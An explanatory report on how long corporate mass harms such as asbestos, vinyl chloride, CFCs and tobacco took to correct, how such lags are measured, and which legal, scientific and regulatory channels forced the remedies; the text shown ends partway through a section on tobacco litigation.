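# How long corporate mass harms took to correct, and what forced the correction

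## What is a correction lag, and how is it measured?

A correction lag is the time from when a firm first knows internally that it is causing a harm to when an effective remedy is in place, meaning a change that substantially reduces the exposure or conduct behind the harm. Critics have asked what companies knew, and why the harm continued afterwards, in well-known cases involving tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer), PFAS (a family of very persistent chemicals) and accounting fraud, and more recently social media. The length of the lag matters because injuries and losses accumulate during it. It may matter more when the cause is an automated optimizer, which is software that adjusts its actions to raise a chosen metric, because the software can change its behaviour many times before a court or regulator acts once.

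The gap between a warning and a ban can reach a century, as it did for asbestos in Britain. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring the workers who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, opens with Deane's warning and the British ban. It estimated that asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and projected some 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years.

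Correction came faster for CFCs. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) dates the signal for action to 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls CFC emissions.

The hundred-year lag for asbestos and the thirteen-year lag for CFCs are not directly comparable, because the first ends at a national ban and the second at an international agreement. Both start with a public warning rather than with anything a company knew. Whether the response to CFCs was late also depends on the endpoint. The agency includes CFCs among its late lessons, while Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, call the reaction to the same 1974 warning an immediate global response. They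 presumably differ over what counts as a response, since the United States banned CFCs in aerosols within three or four years of the warning, long before the treaty.

### Four dates and three intervals

Comparing cases requires the same four dates for each, with three intervals between them: first internal knowledge, first public evidence, the forcing event and the effective remedy. The forcing event is the one after which the firm or the state could no longer put off acting.

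- Secrecy runs from internal knowledge to public evidence.
- Contest runs from public evidence to the forcing event, while the firm, its critics and the state argue over what the evidence means and who should act on it.
- Repair runs from the forcing event to the effective remedy.

The lag is R − K, where K, P, F and R are the four dates in order. It is the sum of three intervals: secrecy (P − K), contest (F − P) and repair (R − F). Suppose a hypothetical firm learns of a harm in 1950, outsiders publish it in 1960, the firm loses a decisive lawsuit in 1985, and it ends the exposure in 1990. Its lag is 40 years, with ten of secrecy, 25 of contest and five of repair. The split matters for shortening lags because even a perfect disclosure law would have removed at most the ten years of secrecy.

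Sometimes outsiders publish about a harm before the firm's records show any awareness of it, so the first subtraction gives a negative number. In those cases, secrecy counts as zero, and the contest starts when there is evidence that the firm knows.

### Why each date is hard to fix

A firm's knowledge, unlike a person's, may be confined to a few employees or one department. One employee may have written a memo that nobody read, or a commissioned study may have gone no further than the medical department. Gee and Greenberg describe an example in *Asbestos*, their chapter for the 2001 volume. Three in-house investigations at Turner Brothers, a British asbestos manufacturer, had found no lung cancer among its workers, though the company doctor admitted that he knew no statistics. In 1953 the firm asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to investigate. He found that workers with 20 or more years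 of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and he published in 1955 despite the directors' attempts to suppress the result.

An attempt to bury a finding is among the strongest proof of knowledge an archive can offer, so for lung cancer the firm knew by 1955 at the latest. In general, the start date comes from the earliest dated document or sworn testimony showing that specific evidence of the harm had reached someone with the authority to change the product or the exposure. An unread memo does not count. A commissioned study counts from the day its results reached such a person, and a board paper counts from its own date. Archives have gaps, and a newly found document can only move the start date earlier, so uncertainty about that date makes the measured lag a minimum.

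The length of a lag also depends on how much evidence counts as knowledge. The European Environment Agency dates the first credible warning about carbon dioxide and climate to 1897, when the science was not settled. For asbestos, a table in the conclusions to the first volume of the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists the full set of diseases as a known risk only from 1965. Measured from that date, the gap before the British ban is 33 years rather than a hundred. This report uses the lower threshold, reasonable grounds for concern about a specific harm, because that is enough for a responsible manager to order a study or cut an exposure. A stricter threshold would shorten the lags, some by a lot.

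The asbestos dates vary partly because asbestos causes several diseases. Researchers identified asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, between 1906 and 1929, its link to lung cancer in 1955, and its link to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, in 1960. The lag is therefore measured for each named harm rather than for the substance as a whole. Otherwise a firm that knew of a minor irritation would seem to have known of a cancer discovered much later.

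First public evidence is dated to the first publication, anywhere, that an outsider could have read and that ties the product or conduct to the harm through data or documented cases. The rule uses availability because attention can come decades after publication, and acceptance varies by country. Nobody refuted Deane's report or the similar ones that her colleagues wrote in 1909 and 1910, but politicians and policy-makers ignored them. Norway accepted research on the damage from acid rain, and on its cause, in 1976, whereas the British authorities did not acknowledge the causal link until 1985. Years of neglect after the first publication count as part of the contest.

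The forcing event is the least certain of the four dates, because identifying it requires a claim about causes. A British government inquiry into asbestos made its recommendations in 1979. In 1982 Yorkshire Television broadcast a documentary about a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma, and the government then put the recommendations into effect. One could argue for either as the forcing event, since the broadcast added urgency to measures the inquiry had already recommended. Under the rule used here, the forcing event is the last event before a binding commitment that was treated as the reason for that commitment, either by the decision-makers or in the record of their decision. If two events still qualify, both are kept and the interval is given as a range.

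The rule dates an effective remedy from the point when measured exposure, sales or emissions had fallen substantially, or from the start of an enforced ban or limit if no such figures exist. Many apparent remedies leave the harm in place. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. Turner Brothers paid some widows £1 a week, but this did not reduce anyone's exposure. A warning label counts only if there is evidence that people use less of the product because of it.

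Dating a correction by when exposure fell, rather than by when a ban took effect, can move the date earlier or later. Asbestos imports into the European Union stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 and were down to 100,000 tonnes by 1993, so most of the fall in new supply came before the bans. Imports are an imperfect guide to exposure, since old insulation continues to shed fibres. Asbestos use also continued in developing countries while Europe was giving it up, so a lag that has ended in one country may still be running in another.

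Sources can disagree about even a well-documented legal date. The European Environment Agency dates the American ban on CFC aerosols to 1977, while *Ozone and CFC's*, a set of University of Leicester course notes, dates it to 1978. A one-year error hardly matters when a lag lasts decades, but it would matter a great deal if the lag were only months.

### The six correction channels

A correction channel is a route by which pressure to stop a harm reaches a firm. It works only if those applying the pressure have access to information about the harm, a motive to use it and the power to compel a change. How they get these differs across the six channels.

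- Litigation needs an injured party who can trace the injury to the firm, damages large enough to pay for the case, and a court that can order discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony.
- Journalism needs a source or a paper trail and an audience for the story, and because reporters cannot compel a firm to change, it also needs someone with that power to respond.
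- Science needs exposure and health records, funding that does not depend on the firm, and an authority willing to act on the findings.
- Regulation has legal power to compel, but it needs information that usually sits with the firm and officials who have more to gain than to lose by using it.
- Markets need a signal that investors, insurers or customers can read and profit from, and they compel only through the price of capital, insurance or lost sales.
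- Disaster makes a harm visible at once, but it needs a public reaction strong enough to move a government or a court that can impose a change.

Few channels have all the information, motive and power they need. *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency chapter that draws the 2001 cases together, describes how the British agriculture ministry had ample power over BSE, or mad cow disease, but answered to the farming industry first and to consumers second. The ministry told the Department of Health about the new disease about 17 months after learning of it. Government scientists in California in the 1930s had the information and the motive to warn about the state's sardine fishery, but they lost their jobs. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers had seen enough to be wary of covering asbestos workers. Their caution protected their own finances for a while, but the factories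 kept running.

Channels probably work best together, when information gathered through one reaches people with power in another. If so, two or three channels may have contributed to a single correction, and naming the one that "forced" it means identifying which missing element was supplied last.

### The *Late lessons* project

The European Environment Agency's two volumes are the closest thing to a standard collection of such histories. David Gee, who had previously worked for trade unions and run Friends of the Earth in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, started the first volume. Poul Harremoës, a professor of environmental engineering, chaired its editorial team. The team picked 14 well-known hazards to workers, the public and the environment, including radiation, benzene, PCBs, acid rain and BSE. It wanted cases where the damage was understood well enough to judge how governments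 and others had handled it, and that would make sense to readers in both Europe and North America.

Each author answered four questions. When did the first credible scientific early warning appear? What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, about the risk, and when? What were the costs and benefits of their action or inaction, and who bore them? What should future decision-makers learn? Most of the authors, who were technical experts rather than economists, could not answer the third question.

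Many of the contributors had also taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The editors acknowledged this and asked for as much objectivity as possible. The chronologies deserve more trust than the judgments of blame, because participants know where the documents are and readers can check dates against their sources. The choice of cases is a bigger limitation for measuring lags, because a collection of notorious failures cannot yield an average. It can still show how long a delay may last and what happened during it.

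The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* appeared in January 2013. It has 20 new case studies in 750 pages, according to *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, a publication notice on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb. According to the volume's introduction, the editors chose topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee, an advisory board and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of occupational and environmental health specialists. Authors now structured their chapters around seven questions, and outside experts reviewed the chapters. The new cases included leaded petrol, tobacco smoke, vinyl chloride and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, as well as contested hazards such as mobile phones. They also included a study of false alarms, added in response to a criticism of the first volume.

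*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) found that the gap between warning and effective action lasted many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. Researchers identified benzene as a powerful bone marrow poison in 1897 and documented the first skin disease from PCBs in 1899, yet serious restrictions on either began only in the 1960s and 1970s. Adequate information often existed well before regulators acted, but it either failed to reach the right people in time or they discounted it.

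Most of the first volume's twelve lessons recommend improving information, through more monitoring, fewer blind spots between disciplines, and more use of what workers and local people know. But in the preface, the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of information. The cases tend to support him. In the mid-1970s, American and British officials had the same evidence about scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, and its possible link to human illness, but only the Americans decided to keep affected animals out of human food and animal feed.

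The concluding chapter of the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) lists short political and financial horizons, cautious scientific conventions and powerful vested interests among the main barriers to timely action. It also describes a form of lock-in, in which a company invests heavily in a plant or process and wants to recover the money before it will reduce the risk. The product sells cheaply because its price leaves out the damage, so safer substitutes struggle to compete. Asbestos, CFCs, PCBs and leaded petrol all held near-monopolies of this kind. Technology also changes while researchers are still confirming the harm, which lets its makers argue that the evidence applies to an older version.

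The second volume criticizes companies more than the first, and its introduction blames irresponsible corporations for most of the historical harms. But the project counts time from a credible scientific warning, so its chronologies mostly measure how long contest and repair took. Measuring the secrecy interval requires the firm's own papers, and the 2013 editors complain that the public often cannot see even the private research that regulators rely on.

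## Why are some harms slow to appear and hard to prove?

Some harms take a long time to correct even when nobody hides anything. The injury may appear decades after the exposure, or it may look exactly like an illness that many people get anyway. In either case, a firm that wants to delay correction can point to genuine doubt about the cause.

### Latency and committed harm

Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the injury. It varies from person to person, so the deaths in any one year come from many earlier years of exposure. Let E(u) be the exposure in year u, r the number of deaths that each unit of exposure eventually causes, and f(s) the share of those deaths that occur s years later. Deaths in year t are then:

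D(t) = r × Σ E(t − s) × f(s), summed over every delay s

Suppose an industry exposes the same number of workers each year from 1950 to 1979. Each year's exposure eventually kills 100 workers: 25 after 30 years, 50 after 40 years and 25 after 50 years. The government bans the substance at the start of 1980. Deaths then run at 25 a year in the 1980s, 75 in the 1990s, 100 in the 2000s, 75 in the 2010s and 25 in the 2020s. All 3,000 deaths come after the ban. On the day of the ban they are committed harm, meaning injury that past exposure has already caused but that is not yet visible. If the government had instead waited until deaths reached 100 a year, it would have acted in 2000, and the extra 20 years of exposure would have caused another 2,000 deaths.

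Gee and Greenberg reproduce a chart by the epidemiologist Julian Peto that plots Britain's asbestos imports against actual and projected deaths from mesothelioma. Deaths peak some 50 to 60 years after imports. Gee and Greenberg put the average latency at about 40 years for mesothelioma and 20 to 25 for lung cancer. The gap between the peaks is longer than the average mesothelioma latency, probably in part because an average taken from cases diagnosed so far leaves out everyone who will fall ill later.

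*Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from the workplace safety regulator HSE, reports 2,146 deaths in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020. That average was around ten times the number in the early 1970s. Yet studies of asbestos fibres in people's lungs indicate that exposure was already falling rapidly during the 1970s. Deaths therefore rose for decades while exposure was falling, and HSE expects them to keep declining slowly through the 2030s. This report dates a remedy from the fall in exposure because, if it used deaths, Britain's correction of asbestos would still count as unfinished.

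Latency also makes each new version of a process hard to criticize, a problem Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". When a factory improves its dust control, nobody can measure the cancer risk under the new conditions for another 20 to 25 years, and by then the conditions have changed again. At a 1964 conference, researchers presented a study of workers from the regulated parts of Turner Brothers' Rochdale factory as a sign that the hazard might be gone, but few of those workers had spent long enough in the cleaner conditions for a cancer to appear. Among the American insulation workers whom the physician Irving Selikoff studied, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up.

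### Diffuse harm and the size of study it needs

A diffuse harm is a small rise in risk spread over many people, so that no single injury can be traced with certainty. Suppose a disease strikes 1.0 in every 1,000 unexposed people over some period, and exposure raises that to 1.2. How many people would a study need? By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. With p₁ and p₂ as the two risks, the number needed in each group is:

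n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001199) / (0.0002)² ≈ 430,000

In a study of that size, we would expect about 430 cases in the unexposed group and 516 in the exposed group. Nothing in the medical records would distinguish the 86 extra cases from the other 430. Few firms employ close to 430,000 people, so a company could cause this harm throughout its workforce and honestly report that it had found nothing. Detecting a tenfold rise, from 1 to 10 per 1,000, would take only about 1,000 people in each group.

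Harm is easier to prove when it takes the form of a signature disease, one so rare without a particular exposure that a few cases point to the cause. Asbestos causes one such disease, mesothelioma, but it also causes lung cancer, which has other causes too. According to UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026), a summary by an asbestos training association, past exposure causes about as many lung cancer deaths in Britain each year as mesothelioma deaths. Statisticians can count the mesothelioma deaths from death certificates, but they have to estimate how many lung cancer deaths asbestos caused.

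### Vinyl chloride

The case of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, shows that a signature disease can bring a correction quickly but may not be enough on its own.

In 1954 the American manufacturers' trade association set a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) for vinyl chloride in workplace air, based on one guinea pig study from the 1930s. In 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical wrote to his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich, another producer, that he was confident regular exposure at 500 ppm would cause "rather appreciable injury", and asked him to keep this opinion confidential (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005, *Vinyl Chloride*). Dow published its animal findings in 1961 and recommended 50 ppm, but the industry kept the 500 ppm limit.

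The first signature disease appeared soon afterwards. In 1964 John Creech, a Goodrich physician, followed up a complaint of tender fingers and found four workers with acroosteolysis, a very rare and painful condition in which bone dissolves. The European Environment Agency's chapter on vinyl chloride describes a private meeting in June 1966 at which company medical staff learned that 6% of the workers who cleaned the vats had the disease. Goodrich asked the other firms to be discreet. Its researchers published an article on 31 cases the following year, but the exposure limit did not change. Creech later testified that the final article omitted the first draft's statement that vinyl chloride was the cause.

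In 1970 P. L. Viola, working in Italy, reported tumours in rats breathing vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm, sixty times the workplace limit. European producers then helped to fund larger experiments at much lower doses by Cesare Maltoni in Bologna. In 1972 American and European companies signed an agreement to keep his results confidential. At a meeting in Washington on 14 November 1972, the American companies heard that animals had developed liver and kidney cancers at 250 ppm, half the level that workers could legally breathe. In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, formally requested all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride.

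Accounts differ on what the industry told NIOSH when they met on 17 July 1973. Retired Supreme Court Justice Clark, sitting on an appeals court, wrote in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975) that the companies revealed the European findings that day. Sass and colleagues say the companies avoided mentioning Maltoni's work, and the European Environment Agency agrees. Those last two accounts share two authors and rely on the same history of the industry, so they are not independent. But that history draws on internal company papers, whereas Clark worked from the court record, which included a chronology the trade association had published. Maltoni had presented his early results at a conference in Bologna that April, where regulators apparently took no notice of them.

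In January 1974, Creech realised that three men who had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels, had all worked in the same Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), a report from the federal public health agency, describes four cases in a section of the plant that employed about 270 people, at a time when the whole United States had about 25 cases a year. Doctors had diagnosed two of the four men with cirrhosis, and only an autopsy revealed the cancer. The men had worked with PVC for 14 to 27 years before they fell ill.

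In *Characteristics of cases of angiosarcoma of the liver among vinyl chloride workers*, Heath, Falk and Creech (1975) calculated that the rate of this cancer across four American plants was at least 400 times the expected rate. At a 400-fold excess, a group of workers with four cases would have been expected to have only 0.01. The probability of seeing four or more by chance is then about 0.01⁴/24, or one in 2.4 billion. An excess that large can be detected from a few cases, without a study of 430,000 people.

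Regulation followed within months:

- On 22 January 1974 Goodrich reported the deaths to NIOSH, and it told the press the next day.
- On 15 February the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, held a hearing at which Maltoni presented his results.
- On 5 April, 73 days after Goodrich's report, OSHA cut the limit to 50 ppm as an emergency measure.
- Later that month, a study that the manufacturers had themselves commissioned found the same liver cancer in 2 of 200 mice at 50 ppm.
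- On 4 October OSHA published a permanent limit of 1 ppm.
- In January 1975 the industry lost its appeal, and the limit came into force on 1 April.

Dow had told OSHA that none of 335 workers it had monitored had developed cancer, which suggested that exposure below 200 ppm was safe. OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) objected that the group was too small and left out many workers with more than 20 years of exposure. As a rule of thumb, when a study of n people finds no cases, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 335 people, that is nearly 1%, which is very high for such a rare cancer.

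For liver cancer, the correction lag ran from November 1972, at the latest, to April 1975, or about two and a half years. For liver damage, it ran from 1959 to the same date, or about 16 years. The substance, firms and remedy were the same, so the fact that the cancer was a signature disease probably explains much of the difference. But acroosteolysis was also a signature disease, and it had led to little change in ten years. Unlike acroosteolysis, the cancer was fatal. By 1974, Goodrich had also made it public, animal experiments had produced the same tumour, and OSHA, created in 1971, had the power to impose a limit.

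The hazard was also fairly easy to control. Clark counted 37 PVC plants in the United States, and Sass and colleagues report that nearly all American plants met the new limit in less than two years. In a personal account for the European Environment Agency, the British scientist Charlie Clutterbuck suspects that if vinyl chloride had caused lung cancer, we might still not know. Suppose a workforce would normally have had ten lung cancer deaths and vinyl chloride added four. Chance alone makes the normal number vary by about three in either direction, so 14 deaths would not have stood out.

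### What courts ask for

A civil court asks whether the exposure caused this claimant's illness, more likely than not. Epidemiology answers a question about groups, and lawyers convert one into the other with a formula called the probability of causation. Let RR be the relative risk, which is the risk in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people. For every case that would have happened anyway, exposed people have RR cases, so RR − 1 of them are extra. The share of extra cases is:

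Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

The probability that the exposure caused a given patient's illness, (RR − 1)/RR, passes one half when the relative risk (RR) passes 2, which is why some American courts treat a doubling of risk as a threshold. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied it to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and rejected evidence that did not show more than a doubling of the risk of birth defects. For angiosarcoma in vinyl chloride workers, a relative risk of 400 gives a probability of 99.75%. For the diffuse harm of 1.2 per 1,000, the formula gives 17%. Under that threshold, all 516 exposed patients would lose their cases, and the firm would pay nothing for the 86 illnesses it caused.

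The formula has a deeper problem, which the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins described in a series of papers from the late 1980s. It counts only the extra cases, but an exposure may also bring forward a disease that someone would have had later. Suppose 100 workers in a factory would have developed cancer by the age of 75 without any exposure. The exposure gives the disease to 50 more and makes the original 100 ill five years earlier. The relative risk by 75 is 1.5, so the formula gives 33%. Yet the exposure harmed all 150, and the probability that it contributed to any one of them becoming ill when they did is 100%. Epidemiologists cannot tell from the usual data how many cases an exposure merely brought forward. If the exposure never prevents the disease, the formula gives a lower limit for the probability of causation, so a relative risk below 2 does not prove that a claimant's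 illness is more likely than not unrelated to the exposure.

When a disease has more than one cause, the probabilities assigned to each can add up to more than 100%. Gee and Greenberg cite a study in which asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50. For a smoker who worked with asbestos, the asbestos multiplied the risk by about 5 and the smoking by about 10, so the formula assigns 80% to asbestos and 90% to smoking. These add up to 170% because many of the cancers needed both causes. A lawyer for either industry can still tell a jury that the other was responsible.

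Time limits on lawsuits are a separate obstacle. If a three-year limit runs from the exposure, it will expire decades before a mesothelioma appears. In 1949 the US Supreme Court held that the limit for a railway worker with silicosis did not start to run until the disease showed itself. In 1963 the House of Lords ruled the opposite way for British steelworkers whose lung disease had begun before anyone could have detected it, and Parliament changed the law that year. The limit for most such claims now runs from when the claimant learned, or should have learned, of the injury. This lets people sue over old exposures, but it does less to deter a firm today. At a discount rate of 5%, a company deciding whether to install ventilation would count a $1 million award payable in 40 years as a cost of about $142,000.

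Sometimes a claimant can prove which product caused an injury but not which company made it. Doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, and years later it caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of the patients' daughters. About 200 companies had sold it, and few families could say whose pills the mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a claimant to sue manufacturers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it had not supplied the mother's pills. A company with 20% of sales would owe $200,000 of a $1 million judgment. Over many cases, each company's payments should roughly match the harm it caused.

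Market-share liability works best when every firm's product carries the same risk. Most American courts have refused to apply it to asbestos because asbestos goods differ widely in how much dust they release. Market-share liability also does not solve the problem of diffuse harm, since the claimant still has to show that the product caused the disease.

### Manufactured doubt, and the case for strong evidence

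Manufactured doubt is the deliberate use of scientific uncertainty to postpone action. Tobacco companies ran the best-known campaign. The vinyl chloride record shows several of the methods, none of which required inventing a false result.

Companies can make a harm harder to prove by editing the conclusions of research. In 1969 researchers at the University of Michigan gave the manufacturers' association a confidential report on acroosteolysis. It recommended enough ventilation to keep vinyl chloride below 50 ppm and warned that workers might not be safe at 500 ppm. An association committee voted seven to three against accepting the report as written. It accepted the report once the cause of the disease was described as unknown, and the version published in 1971 left out the warning about 500 ppm. Goodrich executives then decided against further research into the cause.

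Study design can also hide harm. A study of vinyl chloride workers that the industry commissioned in 1974 reported overall mortality at 75% of the level for American men. This comparison could hide deaths caused by the work, because workers are healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to work. The study also missed most of the workers with the longest exposure. When the independent investigator Joseph Wagoner looked only at people with more than 15 years of exposure, he found 57% more cancer deaths than expected.

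These choices can make a large risk look small. Suppose a substance triples cancer deaths after 20 years but has no effect before then, and long-serving workers account for a fifth of the expected deaths. The ratio of actual to expected deaths across all workers is then (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.4, rather than 3. If the workers' cancer death rate without the exposure would have been 78% of the general population's, the published ratio falls further, to 1.4 × 0.78, or about 1.1.

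Whether vinyl chloride causes brain cancer is harder to judge. In 1988 Richard Doll, who had earlier established the link between asbestos and lung cancer, reviewed the evidence on behalf of the chemical manufacturers. He found 29 brain cancer deaths where about 19.5 were expected, and reported that the excess was not statistically significant. An exact calculation puts it just short of significance at the 5% level. Sass and colleagues note that he did not disclose the funding in the article, and that the manufacturers' association gave £12,000 to the Oxford college he had founded. A 1991 study sponsored by the association found 23 deaths against 12.8 expected, a statistically significant excess. Two years later, two of the four researchers published a retraction, saying that the excess was probably not related to vinyl chloride, after what a newspaper described as months of pressure from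 the industry. One of the two denied being pressured.

The industry's position may still have been right. In *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, Price (2005) replied on behalf of the manufacturers and accused Sass and colleagues of ignoring recent studies that reached the opposite conclusion. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had earlier listed the brain among the affected organs, but in 2008 it no longer found strong epidemiological evidence for a link to brain cancer. A firm can manufacture doubt about a claim that later turns out to be weak, so evidence of bad conduct does not show that the claim is true. The ratios were also all below 2, so a worker with brain cancer would have struggled in court even if the link was real.

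There are good reasons to demand strong evidence. A researcher who tests 20 diseases at the 5% level should expect one to appear elevated by chance, and a regulator who acted on every such result would ban many harmless things. False alarms can also do harm. The American response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came. The US Supreme Court also required strong evidence in 1980, when it struck down OSHA's new limit for benzene because the agency had not shown a significant risk at the existing level.

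The European Environment Agency's study examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation, and accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. This is a useful check on the critics' lists, but it does not measure how often regulators are wrong. The study favours precaution, and it counted an alarm as false only if scientists had since become highly confident that there was no danger.

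The right standard of proof for a rule depends on how much the rule costs and how much harm it would prevent. If a rule costs C and would prevent harm worth H, and p is the probability that the harm is real, the rule is worth adopting when p × H is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H. Doubt lowers p, and an inflated cost estimate raises the threshold C/H. According to a 1997 commentary that CDC published with its original report, an industry-sponsored study put the cost of the 1 ppm limit at more than $25 billion. A later analysis, cited by the European Environment Agency, found that it had cost $278 million. The forecast was about 90 times too high, so a regulator who believed it would have required the probability of harm to be about 90 times higher before acting.

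## How did tobacco companies' internal documents come out, and what did they change?

Lawsuits brought out most of the tobacco industry's internal papers, but only after smokers had been suing and losing for decades. Smokers first sued in the United States in 1954, but their lawyers obtained virtually no company documents until the 1980s, according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999). Between 1994 and 1998, Walburn and her colleagues, acting for the state of Minnesota and a health insurer, extracted about 35 million pages. Few industries have left such a full record of what they knew about a harm they were causing. The papers may not have ended the harm, because cigarette consumption per American adult had peaked around 1963, long before most of them appeared.

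### What was public, and what the companies knew

Researchers suspected cigarettes well before the famous studies of 1950. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the British response to smoking, describes a sixfold rise in lung cancer among men over 45 between 1930 and 1945. Scientists in Nazi Germany had studied the link with smoking before the war. In 1947 the British pathologist Ernest Kennaway pointed to cigarettes after examining post-mortem certificates, but few doctors then accepted arguments based on statistical correlation.

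In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, compared lung cancer patients with other people and found far more heavy smokers among the patients. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* recounts that by 1957 Leroy Burney, the Surgeon General (the US government's chief public health doctor), was testifying that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The Surgeon General's report of 1964 concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* quotes the report's judgment that the effect of cigarettes "far outweighs all other factors".

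Scientists inside the companies had reached much the same view earlier. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research and found that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes a later memorandum about the survey by the company's outside lawyers. According to the memorandum, Teague told them that the law department had advised against circulating the survey, and that he believed Henry Ramm, the general counsel, had advised the company to collect and destroy the copies.

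That December the heads of the largest cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response to the cancer reports. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," they wrote, and promised to cooperate with public health officials and pay for independent research. Every leading American manufacturer except Liggett signed. The body they set up to fund the research later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

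Four years later, three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), toured the American companies and asked whether people there thought smoking caused lung cancer. Everyone they met thought so, except one scientist who had no formal tie to a tobacco company. In 1962 the Reynolds chemist Alan Rodgman described the evidence against cigarettes as overwhelming and the evidence for them as scant. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of BAT's American subsidiary, Brown & Williamson, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

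On lung cancer, the companies mostly concealed their own beliefs, not new evidence. Teague had reviewed published studies, as had Rodgman in a 1955 report that Reynolds withheld for 43 years, so any doctor with a good library could have written something similar. Ciresi and colleagues argue that disclosing Rodgman's early reports at the time would have had dramatic consequences. That may be true in court, where a company's own admission carries more weight than an outsider's study. It is less clear that smokers who had ignored the Surgeon General would have listened to a Reynolds chemist.

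On addiction, however, the companies knew more than published research showed. The 1964 Surgeon General's report called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and no Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive until 1988. By then, Reynolds had spent years studying why Marlboro, made by its rival Philip Morris, sold so well. In 1973, Reynolds researchers attributed Marlboro's success to its less acidic smoke. In ordinary smoke, most nicotine is bound to acids, and the smoker absorbs it slowly. Adding ammonia compounds to the tobacco makes the smoke less acidic, which frees more of the nicotine and delivers a faster "kick". According to a Brown & Williamson document, every American manufacturer except Liggett used ammonia in some of its cigarettes by 1989.

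### Why smokers kept losing

In the early cases, the companies disputed that smoking caused cancer and argued that, even if it did, they could not have foreseen it. In 1960, a Louisiana jury found for Reynolds and another manufacturer against the family of a man named Lartigue. The judge was satisfied that the jurors had decided only the question of whether smoking had caused his cancer. The appeals court upheld the verdict and added that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable". By the time of the trial, Reynolds had held Teague's survey for seven years.

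After warnings appeared on packets in 1966, the companies' lawyers began arguing instead that everybody knew the risks, so anyone who smoked had chosen to. The companies still publicly denied that anyone had proved the risks. The free-choice defence has also worked in South Korea, where the Supreme Court rejected smokers' claims partly because newspapers had reported the dangers since the 1960s. *Epidemiological evidence in law* criticizes that ruling, arguing that many long-term smokers start as children and that addiction limits their freedom to stop. The industry's lawyers had recognized the problem of addiction by 1980, when an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, recorded a law firm's warning that it was the most potent weapon an opposing lawyer could have, because an addicted person's smoking was hard to defend as a free choice.

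The companies also made suing them too expensive. In 1988 a lawyer for Reynolds said the company had won its cases by making its opponents spend all their money. Its lawyers resisted every request for documents until a judge ordered them to comply. They questioned dozens of minor witnesses across the country and obtained confidentiality orders so that one smoker's lawyers could not share documents with another's.

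Suppose a lawyer works for a third of any award, and a case has a 10% chance of winning $1 million. The expected fee is about $33,000. If the company can make the case cost the lawyer more than that, the lawyer will usually not take it, even if strong evidence might have emerged later.

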